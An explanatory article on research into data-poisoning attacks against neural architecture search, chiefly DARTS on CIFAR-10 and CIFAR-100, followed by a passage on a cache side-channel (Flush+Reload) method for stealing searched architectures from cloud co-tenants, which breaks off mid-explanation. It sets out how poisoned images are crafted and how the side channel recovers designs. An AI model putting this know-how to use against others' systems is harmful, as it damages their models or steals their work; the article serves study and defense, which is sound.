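# Sanghyun Hong's research on poisoning attacks against neural architecture search

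## What is neural architecture search, and why might bad data mislead it?

Neural architecture search (NAS) is a method in which an algorithm uses a dataset to choose a neural network's design from a fixed set of options. Sanghyun Hong, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, and three co-authors asked whether an attacker who corrupts part of that dataset can make the search choose a weak design. In *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off*, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that their purpose-built attack barely changed the accuracy of the resulting designs, while random wrong labels did more harm. In a much larger study under the same main title, Coalson, Wang and colleagues (2025) found accuracy losses that look small but can erase much of the improvement people run these searches to get.

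Zachary Coalson is the first author of both versions. He developed the attack and the findings jointly with Huazheng Wang, Qingyun Wu and Hong. When the first version came out, Wu was at Penn State and the other three were at Oregon State. Hong had already studied how an outsider might steal a searched architecture in 2020.

### Architectures, weights and searches

A neural network passes its input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers, each of which does a calculation and passes on the result. The network's architecture is the kinds of layer it has and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers inside the layers, often millions of them, which training adjusts until the network's outputs match the labels in the data. Anyone can keep an architecture, discard its weights and train new ones on other data, which is much of the reason attacks on architecture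 search are interesting.

For a long time people designed architectures by hand, and good designs were valuable. Coalson and colleagues give the example of ResNet, a 2016 design with connections that skip layers, which improved accuracy on the image collection ImageNet by 3.75% with a fifth of its predecessor's parameters. Neural architecture search (NAS) uses an algorithm to do the design work. The user first chooses a search space, which is the set of architectures the algorithm may choose from. The search also needs a method for exploring that space and an objective, usually accuracy on images that the network did not train on, though some searches also reward speed or low use of computing power. *Advances in Neural Architecture Search*, a 2024 survey of the field, lists nearly the same parts, with "evaluation mechanism" in place of the objective.

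The search method can require a lot of computation. Early searches used reinforcement learning, which rewards the algorithm for each good design it proposes, or evolution, which mutates the better designs and drops the worse ones. Both need to give each architecture some training to find out how good it is. One reinforcement-learning search took 2,000 GPU days (a GPU day is one graphics processor running for a day), and one evolutionary search took 3,150.

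### How DARTS works

In *DARTS*, Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018) introduced an algorithm that reduced the computation needed for a search to a few GPU days. They presented it at a conference in 2019, and it was the first algorithm that Coalson and colleagues attacked.

DARTS designs a small block, or cell, and builds the network by stacking copies of it. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) explains that DARTS and most similar searches work this way because searching over one cell is tractable, while searching over every layer would not be. A DARTS cell for images has seven nodes, each holding an intermediate version of the image data. Two nodes take in the outputs of the previous two cells, four middle nodes process the data, and the last node joins the middle nodes' results. Each middle node can receive data from every node before it, which makes 14 possible connections.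 DARTS learns one design for a "normal" cell and another for a "reduction" cell, which shrinks the image data at two points in the network.

The algorithm picks one of eight candidate operations for each connection. Four are convolutions of different sizes and spacings. A convolution slides a small grid of learned weights across the image to detect a certain local pattern, such as an edge. Two are pooling operations, which replace each small patch with its largest or average value. A skip connection passes the data on unchanged, and the eighth option, "none", removes the connection. In a normal cell, only the convolutions have weights to learn, so a cell with few of them extracts fewer useful features from an image.

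Fourteen connections with eight options each give a great many combinations; the search space holds about 10¹⁸ architectures. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, cannot choose among them directly. It works by nudging numbers a little in whichever direction reduces the error, and there is no halfway point between a convolution and a pooling operation to nudge towards. Liu and colleagues made one. During the search every connection carries all eight operations at once, in a weighted blend:

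$$\text{blend}(x) = p_1\, o_1(x) + p_2\, o_2(x) + \dots + p_8\, o_8(x), \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha_k}}{e^{\alpha_1} + e^{\alpha_2} + \dots + e^{\alpha_8}}$$

Here $x$ is the data passing along one connection, $o_1$ to $o_8$ are the eight operations, and $p_k$ is the share of operation $k$ in the blend. Each $\alpha_k$ is an architecture parameter, a learned number that helps determine the share of operation $k$, and every connection has its own eight. The fraction is a softmax, a formula that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. If all eight parameters on a connection are zero, each operation gets a share of 12.5%. If the parameter for one convolution then rises to 1 and the others stay at zero, its share rises to about 28% and each of the others falls to about 10%.

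The single large network that contains all these blends is called the supernet. Besides the usual network weights, it has 14 × 8 = 112 architecture parameters for each of the two kinds of cell, and these 224 parameters determine the design.

Finding good values for them is a problem with one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{\alpha}\; L_{val}(w^*(\alpha), \alpha) \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{w} L_{train}(w, \alpha)$$

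$L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answers are. DARTS computes $L_{train}$ on one part of the data and $L_{val}$ on a held-out part, the validation data. It looks for the architecture parameters that do best on the validation data when the weights $w$ are the best possible for those parameters on the training data. Solving this exactly would require training the supernet to the end after every small change to the design. DARTS instead approximates the fully trained weights by looking ahead one training step. It alternates between moving the architecture parameters a little to lower the validation loss and moving the weights a little to lower the training loss. A simpler variant skips the look-ahead step and uses the current weights as they are; Liu and colleagues found that it ran faster but gave worse designs. They knew of no proof that the procedure converges, but in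 practice it settles down when the step size is suitable.

When the search ends, DARTS reduces the blend of operations to a single design. For each middle node, it keeps the two incoming operations with the largest shares, excluding "none" and taking the two from different earlier nodes, and deletes the rest. It also discards the weights. The user then builds a larger network from the design and trains it from scratch. In Coalson and colleagues' set-up, the search takes 50 passes through the data and the final training takes 600. Liu and colleagues ran the search four times from different random starts, kept the cell that did best on validation data after a short training, and got an error of 2.76% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

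DARTS is a training-based search, which judges candidate architectures by training on data. A training-free search judges them by scores computed on untrained networks, and a hybrid search combines the two. One training-free score, NASWOT, uses the number of separate linear pieces into which an untrained network divides the input space as a sign of how complicated a function the network could represent. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025) objects that this leaves out whether gradient descent could train the network to represent such a function. Training-free searches are attractive because they are fast. The search in that paper needed four GPU hours to find an architecture with a 22.1% error on ImageNet. A search that relies less on the data also gives an attacker less opportunity to influence it by corrupting that data.

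### Poisoned data

Data poisoning is the corruption of part of a training dataset to harm what someone learns from it. The poisoning budget is the share of the data that the attacker may corrupt. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a 1% budget is 500 images. Some attackers want to lower a model's overall accuracy. Others want the model to give the wrong answer for one particular input. These targeted attacks often succeed with a budget below 1%, so researchers have tended to regard them as the practical ones against neural networks.

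An attacker can poison training data without breaking into any system. People collect training images from many places, including the internet, and Coalson and colleagues point out that an attacker can put doctored images on a website and wait for someone to collect them. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for national security studies, cites manipulations of Wikipedia and of LAION, a large public collection of captioned web images, that showed how small changes to a widely copied source can get into the training data of large models.

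Two kinds of poisoning matter for the experiments on NAS. Clean-label poisoning alters images too slightly for a person to notice and keeps their correct labels. An altered picture of a frog still looks like a frog and is still labeled "frog", so a curator who checks the images by eye finds nothing to remove. Any harm comes from how the altered pixels affect the gradients during training. Random label flipping is much cruder. It leaves the images unchanged but replaces some of their labels with randomly chosen wrong ones, so a frog might be labeled "truck". A careful curator could catch this, but real datasets contain many accidental wrong labels, so a test with flipped labels also measures how ordinary labeling mistakes would affect a search.

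### Why a search is an unusual target

Ordinary poisoning damages a model's weights, so a victim who discovers it can clean the data and retrain. In NAS, the data also determine the model's design, and training the final model on clean data will not restore a convolution that the search discarded. To isolate this effect, Hong and colleagues ran DARTS on poisoned data and then trained the resulting architecture on clean data, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the design.

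In DARTS, corrupted training images can distort the supernet's weights, and the architecture parameters then adapt to those weights. Corrupted validation images can affect the architecture parameters directly.

The damage is also hard to notice. Someone who trains a well-known architecture on a standard dataset knows roughly what accuracy to expect, but people run a search because nobody knows the best architecture for the task. The search space is also far too large to check. At one architecture per second, going through all 10¹⁸ in the DARTS space would take about 32 billion years. Coalson and colleagues conclude that the victim cannot tell whether the result is below the best available. That seems right for moderate losses but too strong for large ones, since a user can always download a ResNet and see whether it beats the searched network. A design that falls a percentage point or two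 short of what a clean search would have found may still look respectable, yet a good search can beat the random baseline, the accuracy of architectures picked at random from the same space, by only that much. A user who does grow suspicious may rerun the search repeatedly on the same bad data, and Coalson and colleagues count that wasted computing as a second kind of harm.

The last stage of DARTS gives some reason to doubt that poisoning will work, because it uses only the ranking of the operations. Cutting a convolution's share on some connection from 28% to 20% doesn't change the final architecture if the convolution is still among the two strongest operations. The poison has to change the order on enough connections to harm the network, while most of the images are still clean and push the search towards the better operations.

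Before this work, *Poisoning the Search Space in Neural Architecture Search* (2021) described how to attack ENAS, an earlier search algorithm that needs little computation, by tampering with its search space rather than the data. The paper notes that few people had studied how well NAS itself withstands attack. This attack requires access to the victim's list of candidate operations, whereas corrupted images can arrive with the dataset.

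### Two versions

Coalson and colleagues posted the first version of their paper as a preprint in May 2024, with the subtitle *Poisoning Attacks on Neural Architecture Search*. It covers one algorithm, DARTS, and one dataset, CIFAR-10. DARTS suited them because it uses gradient descent, so an attacker can use the same gradients to craft poisoned images with a manageable amount of computation. They also argued that if DARTS withstands poisoning, later algorithms that build on it should too. This is a reasonable guess for close relatives of DARTS, but we can't infer from it how poisoning would affect a search that never trains its candidates.

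The enlarged version appeared in December 2025 in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, with a new subtitle, *On the Robustness of NAS to Data Poisoning*. It tests four algorithms that represent different approaches to search against four poisoning attacks, one of which the authors tailored to NAS. It also adds a second dataset, CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes compared with CIFAR-10's 10.

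## How was the attack built, and why did random wrong labels do more harm?

In their 2024 preprint, Coalson and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's algorithm and its search space. The attacker can alter 1, 5 or 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images (500, 2,500 or 5,000 images) but must leave the labels correct. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range.

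Few real attackers would know this much about their victim. Hong and his coauthors assumed this knowledge because they were auditing the algorithm, and a search that withstands a well-informed attacker should also withstand one who knows less and uses the same method. One important limit is that the attacker still can't predict the random choices in the victim's run, such as the starting weights.

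### Finding the worst architectures

To steer a search towards bad architectures, an attacker needs to know what a bad one looks like. Coalson and colleagues found out with a procedure they call anti-search, which runs a search algorithm with its goal reversed:

$$L_{anti} = -L_{search} - \lambda\, L_{aux}$$

$L_{search}$ is the loss that the search normally minimises. $L_{aux}$ is any second goal, such as a fast network, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that goal. DARTS has only the first goal, so anti-search on DARTS maximises the cross-entropy. This standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labeled class. It is close to zero when the network confidently predicts that class and large when it confidently predicts another.

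Over five runs, anti-search produced architectures with an average accuracy of 93.46% after full training. Normal DARTS averaged 97.20%, and the random baseline averaged 96.88% over five architectures. The best normal cell from the original DARTS study has four convolutions among its eight operations. The worst anti-search cell has none, and nearly all its operations are pooling. Pooling summarises features that convolutions have extracted, so a cell made of pooling has little to summarise and discards information at every step.

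An attacker who fully controlled the outcome of the search could lower the victim's accuracy by about 3.7 percentage points, or possibly more, since anti-search follows gradients and may miss even worse designs. Running DARTS instead of picking an architecture at random gains only 0.32 points, or 32 more correct answers on the 10,000 test images. That margin depends on how the random baseline is set up. Coalson and colleagues averaged five random architectures without any selection, while Liu and colleagues, in the original DARTS study, took the best of 24 after a short trial and reported a baseline of 96.71%.

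### The poison-crafting objective

The attacker now needs images that push DARTS away from convolutions. The gradient of an architecture parameter shows directly whether an image favours its operation: a negative gradient raises the parameter and a positive one lowers it. Coalson and colleagues therefore looked for changes to the pixels that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L_{adv} = \sum_{\text{non-convolutions}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_o} \;-\; \sum_{\text{convolutions}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_o}$$

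$L$ is the cross-entropy of the supernet on the poisoned image with its correct label, $\alpha_o$ is the architecture parameter of operation $o$, and the sums run over all connections. $L_{adv}$ is very negative when the non-convolutions have negative gradients and the convolutions have positive ones. The shares on a connection come from a softmax, so adding the same amount to all eight parameters does not change the shares. The eight gradients must therefore sum to zero, which means that any push towards the non-convolutions as a group comes with an equal push away from the convolutions.

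As written, the objective doesn't fully match the attacker's aim, because it also rewards a push towards "none", which DARTS ignores when it picks the final operations. Poison that raised only the share of "none" would shrink every other share on that connection in proportion, leaving their order unchanged.

An example with invented numbers shows how the objective works and why it can fail. One connection has two candidate operations, a convolution and a skip connection. Both parameters start at zero, so each operation has a 50% share. A poisoned image produces a gradient of +0.3 for the convolution and −0.3 for the skip connection, which gives $L_{adv} = -0.3 - 0.3 = -0.6$. If DARTS took one step of size 1 on this image alone, the convolution's parameter would fall to −0.3 and the skip connection's would rise to +0.3. The shares would become 35% and 65%, so DARTS would choose the skip connection.

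But with a 10% budget there are nine clean images for every poisoned one. Suppose each of them pulls the other way with a third of the strength, giving −0.1 for the convolution and +0.1 for the skip connection. The average gradient for the convolution is then

$$\frac{0.3 - 9 \times 0.1}{10} = -0.06$$

and the convolution's share rises to 53%. Ten clean images would have raised it to 55%. The poison has cost the convolution two points of its share, and the final architecture is the same. To break even, a poisoned image would have to pull nine times as hard as the average clean one. At a 5% budget it would have to pull 19 times as hard, and at 1%, 99 times.

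### Making the poisoned images

The crafting algorithm chooses images at random and gives each a set of pixel changes, which it improves over 250 rounds. In each round, it adds the changes to the images, applies the random flips and crops common in training, and computes $L_{adv}$ on one or more supernets the attacker has trained in advance. It then adjusts the pixels to lower the average $L_{adv}$ and cuts back any change larger than 16. It uses flips and crops so that the poison still works when the victim's training applies its own.

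A supernet changes a great deal during a search, so an image that produces the right gradients at the end may not do so at the start. Coalson and colleagues therefore tried two versions of the attack. One used a single supernet trained for 50 passes through the data, the length of a full DARTS search. The other used six supernets, trained for 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 passes. They adapted the code of an earlier poisoning attack, Witches' Brew. To save computation, they left out two refinements used in previous attacks: restarting the crafting from several random starting points, and simulating a few of the victim's training steps so that the poison could account for how the network would react to it.

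For comparison, they tested two kinds of corruption that need no planning. One flips labels at random, and the other adds random Gaussian noise to the pixels, within the same limit of 16. The table shows test accuracy after retraining on clean data, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Corruption | 1% of images | 5% of images | 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored attack, one supernet | 97.03 ± 0.20 | 97.26 ± 0.16 | 97.12 ± 0.11 |
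| Tailored attack, six supernets | 97.07 ± 0.06 | 97.07 ± 0.18 | 97.18 ± 0.15 |
| Gaussian noise | 97.15 ± 0.19 | 97.19 ± 0.04 | 97.06 ± 0.09 |
| Random label flipping | 97.05 ± 0.09 | 96.20 ± 0.46 | 96.37 ± 0.47 |

*For comparison: clean DARTS 97.20 ± 0.14, random baseline 96.88 ± 0.25, anti-search 93.46 ± 0.12.*

The tailored attack was no more effective than noise. Accuracy averaged 97.12% across its six results and 97.13% across the three for noise, both within a tenth of a percentage point of clean DARTS. Using more poison didn't make the attack more effective either.

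Wrong labels lowered the average by 1.00 point at the 5% budget and 0.83 at 10%, which took it below the random baseline. A victim would have done better to skip the search and pick an architecture at random. Judging by the reported spreads, the loss compared with clean DARTS is unlikely to be chance at either budget. The evidence for a difference from the random baseline is weaker. That difference is about 2.9 standard errors at 5% but only 2.1 at 10%, which would fail the usual test of significance with five runs on each side. The difference between the losses at 5% and 10% is far too small to be meaningful. At 1%, the budget that makes targeted poisoning seem practical, none of the methods had a clear effect.

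### Why did the tailored attack fail?

Coalson and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is the conflict in the toy case. A targeted attack on an ordinary network is meant to make it misclassify one particular picture, which the network can do while staying accurate on everything else. An attack on a search has the opposite goal to the search itself, so every clean image counteracts the attack.

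The other explanation is poor transfer. The attacker crafts the poison on supernets with particular weights, and the victim's supernet will have different ones. An image that produces the gradients the attacker wants in one network may produce ordinary gradients in another. Random flips and crops, and the look-ahead step in DARTS, add more differences.

The preprint measures only test accuracy, so its results can't separate these explanations. Poison that transfers to the victim's network but is too weak to change any rankings would look the same as poison that doesn't transfer. Using six supernets should have helped if transfer were the main problem, and it didn't. This is only modest evidence, though, because the six were chosen to cover different stages of training, and the victim's network may differ from all of them in other ways. A better test would be to feed the poisoned images to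 a fresh supernet and look at the gradients. If they still favoured non-convolutions, the conflict of objectives would be the likelier explanation.

DARTS's data split probably weakened the attack further. Liu and colleagues hold out half of the CIFAR-10 training images as validation data. The attack's objective requires the poisoned images to act directly on the architecture parameters, but Coalson and colleagues chose which images to poison at random, so only about half of them would have done so.

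Being outnumbered can't be the full explanation, because wrong labels changed the architectures even when they were outnumbered 19 to 1 at the 5% budget.

### Why did wrong labels work?

Coalson and colleagues examined the worst architecture each method produced. The architectures from the tailored attack and Gaussian noise had three to five convolutions in the normal cell and no pooling. The one from label flipping had a single convolution, and the rest were skip connections. The researchers suggest that wrong labels contradict what the images show, and that DARTS may select skip connections because these are less likely to add error.

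Part of the explanation may be that convolutions have weights, so they can memorise that a certain frog is labeled "truck". This lowers the loss on the training half but doesn't help on the validation half, where the wrong labels belong to other pictures. Skip connections have no weights, so they can't memorise labels. Wrong labels in the validation half also raise the loss most when the network is confident in the correct class. Suppose a network gives a frog picture a 95% probability of being a frog and 1% of being a truck. The cross-entropy is 0.05 if the label is "frog" and 4.6, about 90 times as much, if the label is "truck". A small number of wrong labels can therefore raise the average loss considerably. A clean-label attack lacks this advantage because it keeps the labels correct.

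Simon, Koniusz and colleagues (2021) had already found the same preference under much heavier noise. In *Towards a Robust Differentiable Architecture Search under Label Noise*, they gave half of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels and counted the operations that DARTS chose over five runs. Most of the operations it chose for the normal cell had no weights. The researchers describe DARTS as giving up learning capacity to avoid fitting the noise.

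DARTS also tends to favor skip connections too heavily on clean data. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DARTS-*, showed that a skip connection has an advantage over the other candidates and can overtake them even when it starts out behind. *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019) found that the standard algorithm often produces degenerate architectures that do poorly on new images. In *Adaptive Channel Allocation for Robust Differentiable Architecture Search* (2022), the test error over five runs of DARTS rose and fell with the share of skip connections. So label flipping may just push DARTS into a failure it was already prone to. If some runs collapsed and others didn't, that would fit the wide spreads at 5 and 10%, which are about three times the spread for clean DARTS. This remains a guess, because the preprint shows only the worst cell for each method.

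The results hardest to reconcile with this account come from Chen, Song and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness of Neural Architecture Search Under Label Noise*. They gave 60% of the CIFAR-10 images wrong labels, ran DARTS and retrained the architectures on clean labels, much as Coalson and colleagues did later. With wrong labels in both the training and validation data, accuracy was 96.69%, against 96.98% for a clean search. That loss is 0.29 points, whereas Coalson and colleagues found a loss of a full point with only 5% wrong labels. Accuracy was lower when the wrong labels were only in the validation data (96.22%) or only in the training data (95.42%). If more noise simply meant more skip connections and lower accuracy, corrupting both should have reduced accuracy the most.

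Some of the disagreement may come from the set-ups. Chen and colleagues used 45,000 images for training and 5,000 for validation, whereas the original DARTS split is even, and they give one figure per setting with no measure of spread. Given how much the runs with flipped labels varied in 2024, a single figure could easily be off by half a point. Together, the two studies suggest that wrong labels can make DARTS choose a worse architecture, but nobody has established how much worse, and the harm doesn't seem to grow steadily with the number of wrong labels.

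Chen and colleagues also proved that wrong labels don't always do this damage. If they are spread evenly over the classes and a search ranks networks by accuracy, the noise lowers every score but keeps the order, given enough images. With ten classes and 10% wrong labels, a network with a true accuracy of 97% would score about 87.3% on the noisy data, and one with 94% would score about 84.7%. DARTS sets its architecture parameters using cross-entropy, which has no such guarantee.

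In a more extreme experiment with a similar result, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (*Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels*, 2021) trained a different kind of supernet on entirely random labels. When they picked the architecture by validation accuracy, it reached 80.60% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.11% when the labels were correct. When they picked it by how far its weights had moved during training, a sign of how quickly it learns, it reached 93.45% with random labels and 93.76% with correct ones. The harm depended on how the search evaluated its candidates, so the result for DARTS is a poor guide to other algorithms. Coalson and colleagues tested four of them in 2025.

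A real victim would probably train the final network on the same wrongly labeled data used in the search, so retraining on clean data leaves out most of the harm. When Chen and colleagues trained the architecture from a clean search on data with 60% wrong labels, its accuracy fell from 96.98% to 81.01%, about ten times the largest loss they found from the choice of architecture.

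## Which search methods did poisoning harm in the larger study?

The 2024 results came only from DARTS, with five runs per setting, so they couldn't show whether other search algorithms would respond similarly. In 2025, Coalson and colleagues tested four algorithms and four attacks, which let them compare different kinds of search.

They also added CIFAR-100, which is much harder because it has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The random baseline on CIFAR-10 is about 97%, so neither a good search nor a poisoned one is likely to score very differently from it.

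### Two ways to measure the damage

Coalson and colleagues found that poisoning can substantially reduce the accuracy gain expected from these searches. Accuracy fell only marginally, even when the poisoning budget was large, but people run these searches to gain only a few percentage points.

A simple way to put a number on such a loss is to take the random baseline as the starting point:

$$\text{share of gain lost} = \frac{A_{clean} - A_{poisoned}}{A_{clean} - A_{random}}$$

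Each $A$ is the accuracy, after full training, of architectures from a clean search, a poisoned search or random choice. A loss of 100% means that the poisoned search does as well as random choice, and a higher loss means that it does worse. For example, if a clean search gains one point over random choice, a 150% loss puts the poisoned search half a point below random choice.

The 2024 preprint doesn't include this calculation, but it can be done for DARTS from the preprint's figures. The clean search gained 0.32 points over the random baseline. With 5% of labels flipped, accuracy fell by 1.00 point, which is 313% of that gain. The table gives the same calculation for every setting in the preprint. A negative number means the poisoned search did slightly better than the clean one.

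| Corruption | 1% of images | 5% of images | 10% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored attack, one supernet | 53% | −19% | 25% |
| Tailored attack, six supernets | 41% | 41% | 6% |
| Gaussian noise | 16% | 3% | 44% |
| Random label flipping | 47% | 313% | 259% |

A search that still uses mostly good data can do worse than no search at all, and the make-up of the DARTS search space helps explain why. Leaving out "none", four of the seven operations are convolutions, so a normal cell that picks its eight operations evenly at random has 4.6 convolutions on average. The best cell in the original DARTS study had four. Random choice therefore gets about the right number of convolutions without using any data, and it produces a cell with one or none only about once in 75 tries. A poisoned search can keep moving in a bad direction until it reaches designs that random choice would rarely produce.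 The worst cell that label flipping produced in 2024 had one convolution.

### Is performance gain the right measure?

For someone deciding whether to run a search, the useful comparison is with picking an architecture at random or downloading a standard one, since a search that can't beat those has wasted the computing time. Someone using the finished model may care more about its mistakes. In the 2024 figures, flipping 5% of the labels raised the error rate from 2.80% to 3.80%, so the model made about 36% more mistakes, which is more than a marginal increase but less dramatic than the 313% figure.

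The gain measure is noisy because it divides by a small number. Given the spread in the preprint, the averages of two batches of five unpoisoned DARTS runs would typically differ by about 0.09 points, which is 28% of the gain. Most of the percentages in the table, including the 53% for the tailored attack, are therefore compatible with no effect. With ten runs in each batch, the typical difference would fall only to about 20% of the gain.

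The gain is also uncertain. Its standard error in the 2024 data is about 0.13 points, and moving the gain up or down by that much gives a range of about 220% to 520% instead of 313%. The percentage also depends on the baseline. The original DARTS study reported a gain of 0.53 points over its own, stronger random baseline, and a one-point loss is 189% of that gain.

A more basic objection is that a search can score badly on this measure because its gain was small to begin with. If an algorithm gains 0.05 points on clean data, a drop of 0.08 points is 160% of its gain, though both numbers are negligible in practice. The 2025 paper reports both marginal drops in accuracy and substantial losses of the expected gain. Both can be true only if the gains were small, since losing most of a ten-point gain would not be a marginal drop.

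None of this shows that NAS is robust. If the gains are so small that ordinary variation between runs can hide them, users have little reason to count on them even with clean data. But the percentages are a poor guide to an attack's strength and are best read alongside the loss in points.

### Training-based and training-free searches

Coalson and colleagues found that training-based searches were the least robust to poisoning, which they attributed to these methods' reliance on data. Training-free searches were the most robust, but the architectures they found performed about as well as architectures chosen at random from the search space.

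The difference in robustness is unsurprising given how the two kinds of search use data. DARTS passes through the dataset 50 times. With 5% of CIFAR-10's training images poisoned, it processes 2,500 corrupted images per pass, or 125,000 over the whole search counting repeats, and each one can affect the supernet's weights or the architecture parameters every time it is processed. A typical training-free search computes its scores from one small batch of images. About five images in a batch of 100 would be corrupted, and their influence couldn't build up because the search involves no training.

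Some training-free scores don't use labels. NASWOT's count of linear pieces is one example, and another score uses the network's gradients at its starting weights to estimate how easily it could be trained. Flipping labels can't change such a score, and no experiment is needed to establish this. But the score is immune only because it ignores the labels, which define the task, so the search would return the same architecture whether they separated frogs from trucks or indoor pictures from outdoor ones.

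*Revisiting Training Free NAS Metrics* (2023) found that training-free scores did well mainly because they were highly correlated with the number of parameters in the network, which happened to predict accuracy on the standard NAS benchmarks. It concluded that the scores are an unnecessarily complicated way to do much the same job as counting parameters. A parameter count doesn't depend on data, so poisoning can't change it. In the DARTS space, counting parameters would also favor convolutions, the operations that the 2024 attack tried to remove.

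This fits the robustness well, but it doesn't fully explain why the training-free searches did no better than random choice. If size predicts accuracy, a search that picks large networks should beat a random one. Size may matter only up to a point. It separates a cell of convolutions from a cell of pooling operations, but a random cell usually has enough convolutions already, so adding a few more may gain very little. The 2023 paper proposed a score that involves some training. This score includes information that the parameter count doesn't, and it had a clear advantage where size didn't help rank networks. It also took less computation than the training-free scores, so speed alone isn't a reason to avoid training.

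Training-free search may also seem robust because attacks made for other kinds of search have nothing to act on. The tailored attack of 2024, for example, corrupted the gradients of the architecture parameters, and a search that only scores untrained networks has no such parameters. An attacker who targeted a particular training-free score could try to craft images that make poor architectures score well. This would achieve little if the score really does behave like a parameter count, but a score that responded more to the images would be easier to manipulate.

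How much is robustness worth if it comes from ignoring the data? Suppose a training-free search gains nothing over random choice, while a training-based one gains $G$ points on clean data and loses $3.13G$ on poisoned data, as DARTS did in 2024 with 5% of the labels flipped. If the chance of poisoning is $q$, the average gain of the training-based search is

$$G - 3.13\,G\,q$$

which stays above zero until $q$ reaches 32%. So a user who cared only about average accuracy should prefer the training-based search unless the chance of poisoning were about one in three or higher. Deliberate attacks are surely rarer than that. Ordinary labeling mistakes are not rare, though, and for a dataset collected from the web with little checking, 5% wrong labels is a realistic possibility.

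The calculation leaves out the computation each method needs. Including it would weaken the case for training-based search, but it wouldn't help training-free search much, because random choice is just as robust and needs no computation. Training-free search is worth running only where it beats random choice, and in these results it mostly didn't.

### Searching on handwritten digits

In the 2025 paper, Coalson and colleagues found that searches without poison can produce architectures with improved accuracy even when they use unrelated data such as MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits.

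This amounts to replacing all of the data, whereas the largest poisoning budget in 2024 was 10%. MNIST's handwritten digits are unrelated to frogs and trucks, and its images have no color, texture or background. If a search worked by fitting the design closely to the images it was given, searching on MNIST should have produced a poor design.

The simplest explanation is that a search learns only general things from its data, such as that a cell needs some convolutions and not too much pooling. It can learn this from digits as well as from photographs, since recognizing a pen stroke or the edge of a wing requires detecting local patterns. People who use these searches already rely on this to some extent. For example, the original DARTS researchers searched on CIFAR-10 and reused the cell for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and cover many more classes.

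A less flattering explanation is that nearly every architecture in the search space is decent, so almost any search will return a decent one, whatever the data. The improvement in accuracy counts against this, since it suggests that the searches did learn something from the digits. It is harder to say how much they learned, because they beat random choice by so little.

The MNIST result also helps explain which kinds of corruption do harm. The digits are irrelevant to the final task, but their labels are correct, so an operation that extracts useful features still lowers the loss on both the training and validation images. Wrong labels break this connection between features and answers, which would explain why flipped labels harmed DARTS in 2024 and Gaussian noise didn't. Noise removes a little information about what each class looks like, but the search apparently didn't depend on that information.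 To do damage, an attacker has to make the data misleading about which operations work. Even that may not harm every search, as Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed.

### Defending a search

Coalson and colleagues also discuss possible countermeasures. With a 5% poisoning budget on CIFAR-10, a hypothetical filter that removed 80% of the wrong labels and 2% of the correct ones would leave 500 of the 2,500 wrong labels among about 47,000 images, or roughly 1%. Label flipping had no clear effect at that level in the 2024 experiments. The filter should therefore undo most of the damage from label flipping, but it would not stop clean-label poison.

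A defense for NAS can also do harm if it discards useful images or makes the search less sensitive to all of its data, which may lower accuracy on a clean dataset by a few tenths of a point. That loss might be acceptable in exchange for protecting an ordinary classifier, but for DARTS on CIFAR-10 it would erase the entire gain over a random architecture.

The small margins also make it hard to tell a partly successful defense from a failed one. Suppose poisoning lowers a search's result by half a point and a defense recovers 0.25 points. In the 2024 runs with 5% of labels flipped, the standard deviation was 0.46 points. If the spread stayed that wide, comparing ten defended runs with ten undefended ones would give a standard error of about 0.21, and a real improvement of 0.25 would usually be indistinguishable from chance. It would take about 27 runs on each side for the expected improvement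 to equal two standard errors, and every run includes a search and a full training. Detecting a defense that restored nearly all of a large loss would take far fewer runs.

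## How does this connect to Hong's work on stealing architectures, and what does it mean for automated machine learning?

Four years before the poisoning preprint, Hong studied an attacker who instead aims to copy a good architecture that someone else paid to find. At the University of Maryland, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2020) showed in *How to Own NAS in Your Spare Time* that a cloud customer could reconstruct a searched architecture by watching how another customer's program used the processor they shared.

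The motive for stealing an architecture is mostly money. The search that produced NASNet, an image-classification design, took almost 40,000 GPU hours, and companies keep such designs as trade secrets or patent them. An architecture can also be worth more to a thief than a trained model, because the architecture often works for other tasks.

### What a shared cache reveals

A side channel is information that a computation leaks through its physical or hardware behaviour. Here the leak comes from the cache, a small, fast memory where a processor keeps recently used code and data. Cloud companies often run several customers' virtual machines on one physical computer, and those machines may share the last level of cache.

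Hong and colleagues used a known technique called Flush+Reload. The attacker removes a piece of shared library code from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long it takes to load again. A fast load means the victim's program has just run that code. Most people build networks with the same few open-source libraries, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, so the attacker can learn in advance which code performs a convolution, an addition and so on. By monitoring all of these pieces of code, the attacker gets a list of the operations the network performed and when each one started. One pass through the network is enough, since the list doesn't depend on the input. Running the network on a GPU did not hide the operations.

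The list doesn't show how the operations connect or how large they are. To recover those details, previous remote attacks relied on the attacker knowing the network's family, for example that it was some kind of ResNet, so they couldn't steal a new design. Hong and colleagues instead generated every possible wiring and eliminated the ones that didn't fit.

The attacker can infer some of the connections between layers from the operations. An addition needs two inputs, so it marks a place where two branches of the network meet. The list doesn't show where those branches split, so each possible splitting point gives another candidate architecture. Larger calculations take longer, so the attacker can use timing to eliminate candidates. The attacker times layers of many sizes on similar hardware beforehand, looks up which sizes match the victim's timings, and rejects any candidate in which one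 layer's output would not fit the next layer's input.

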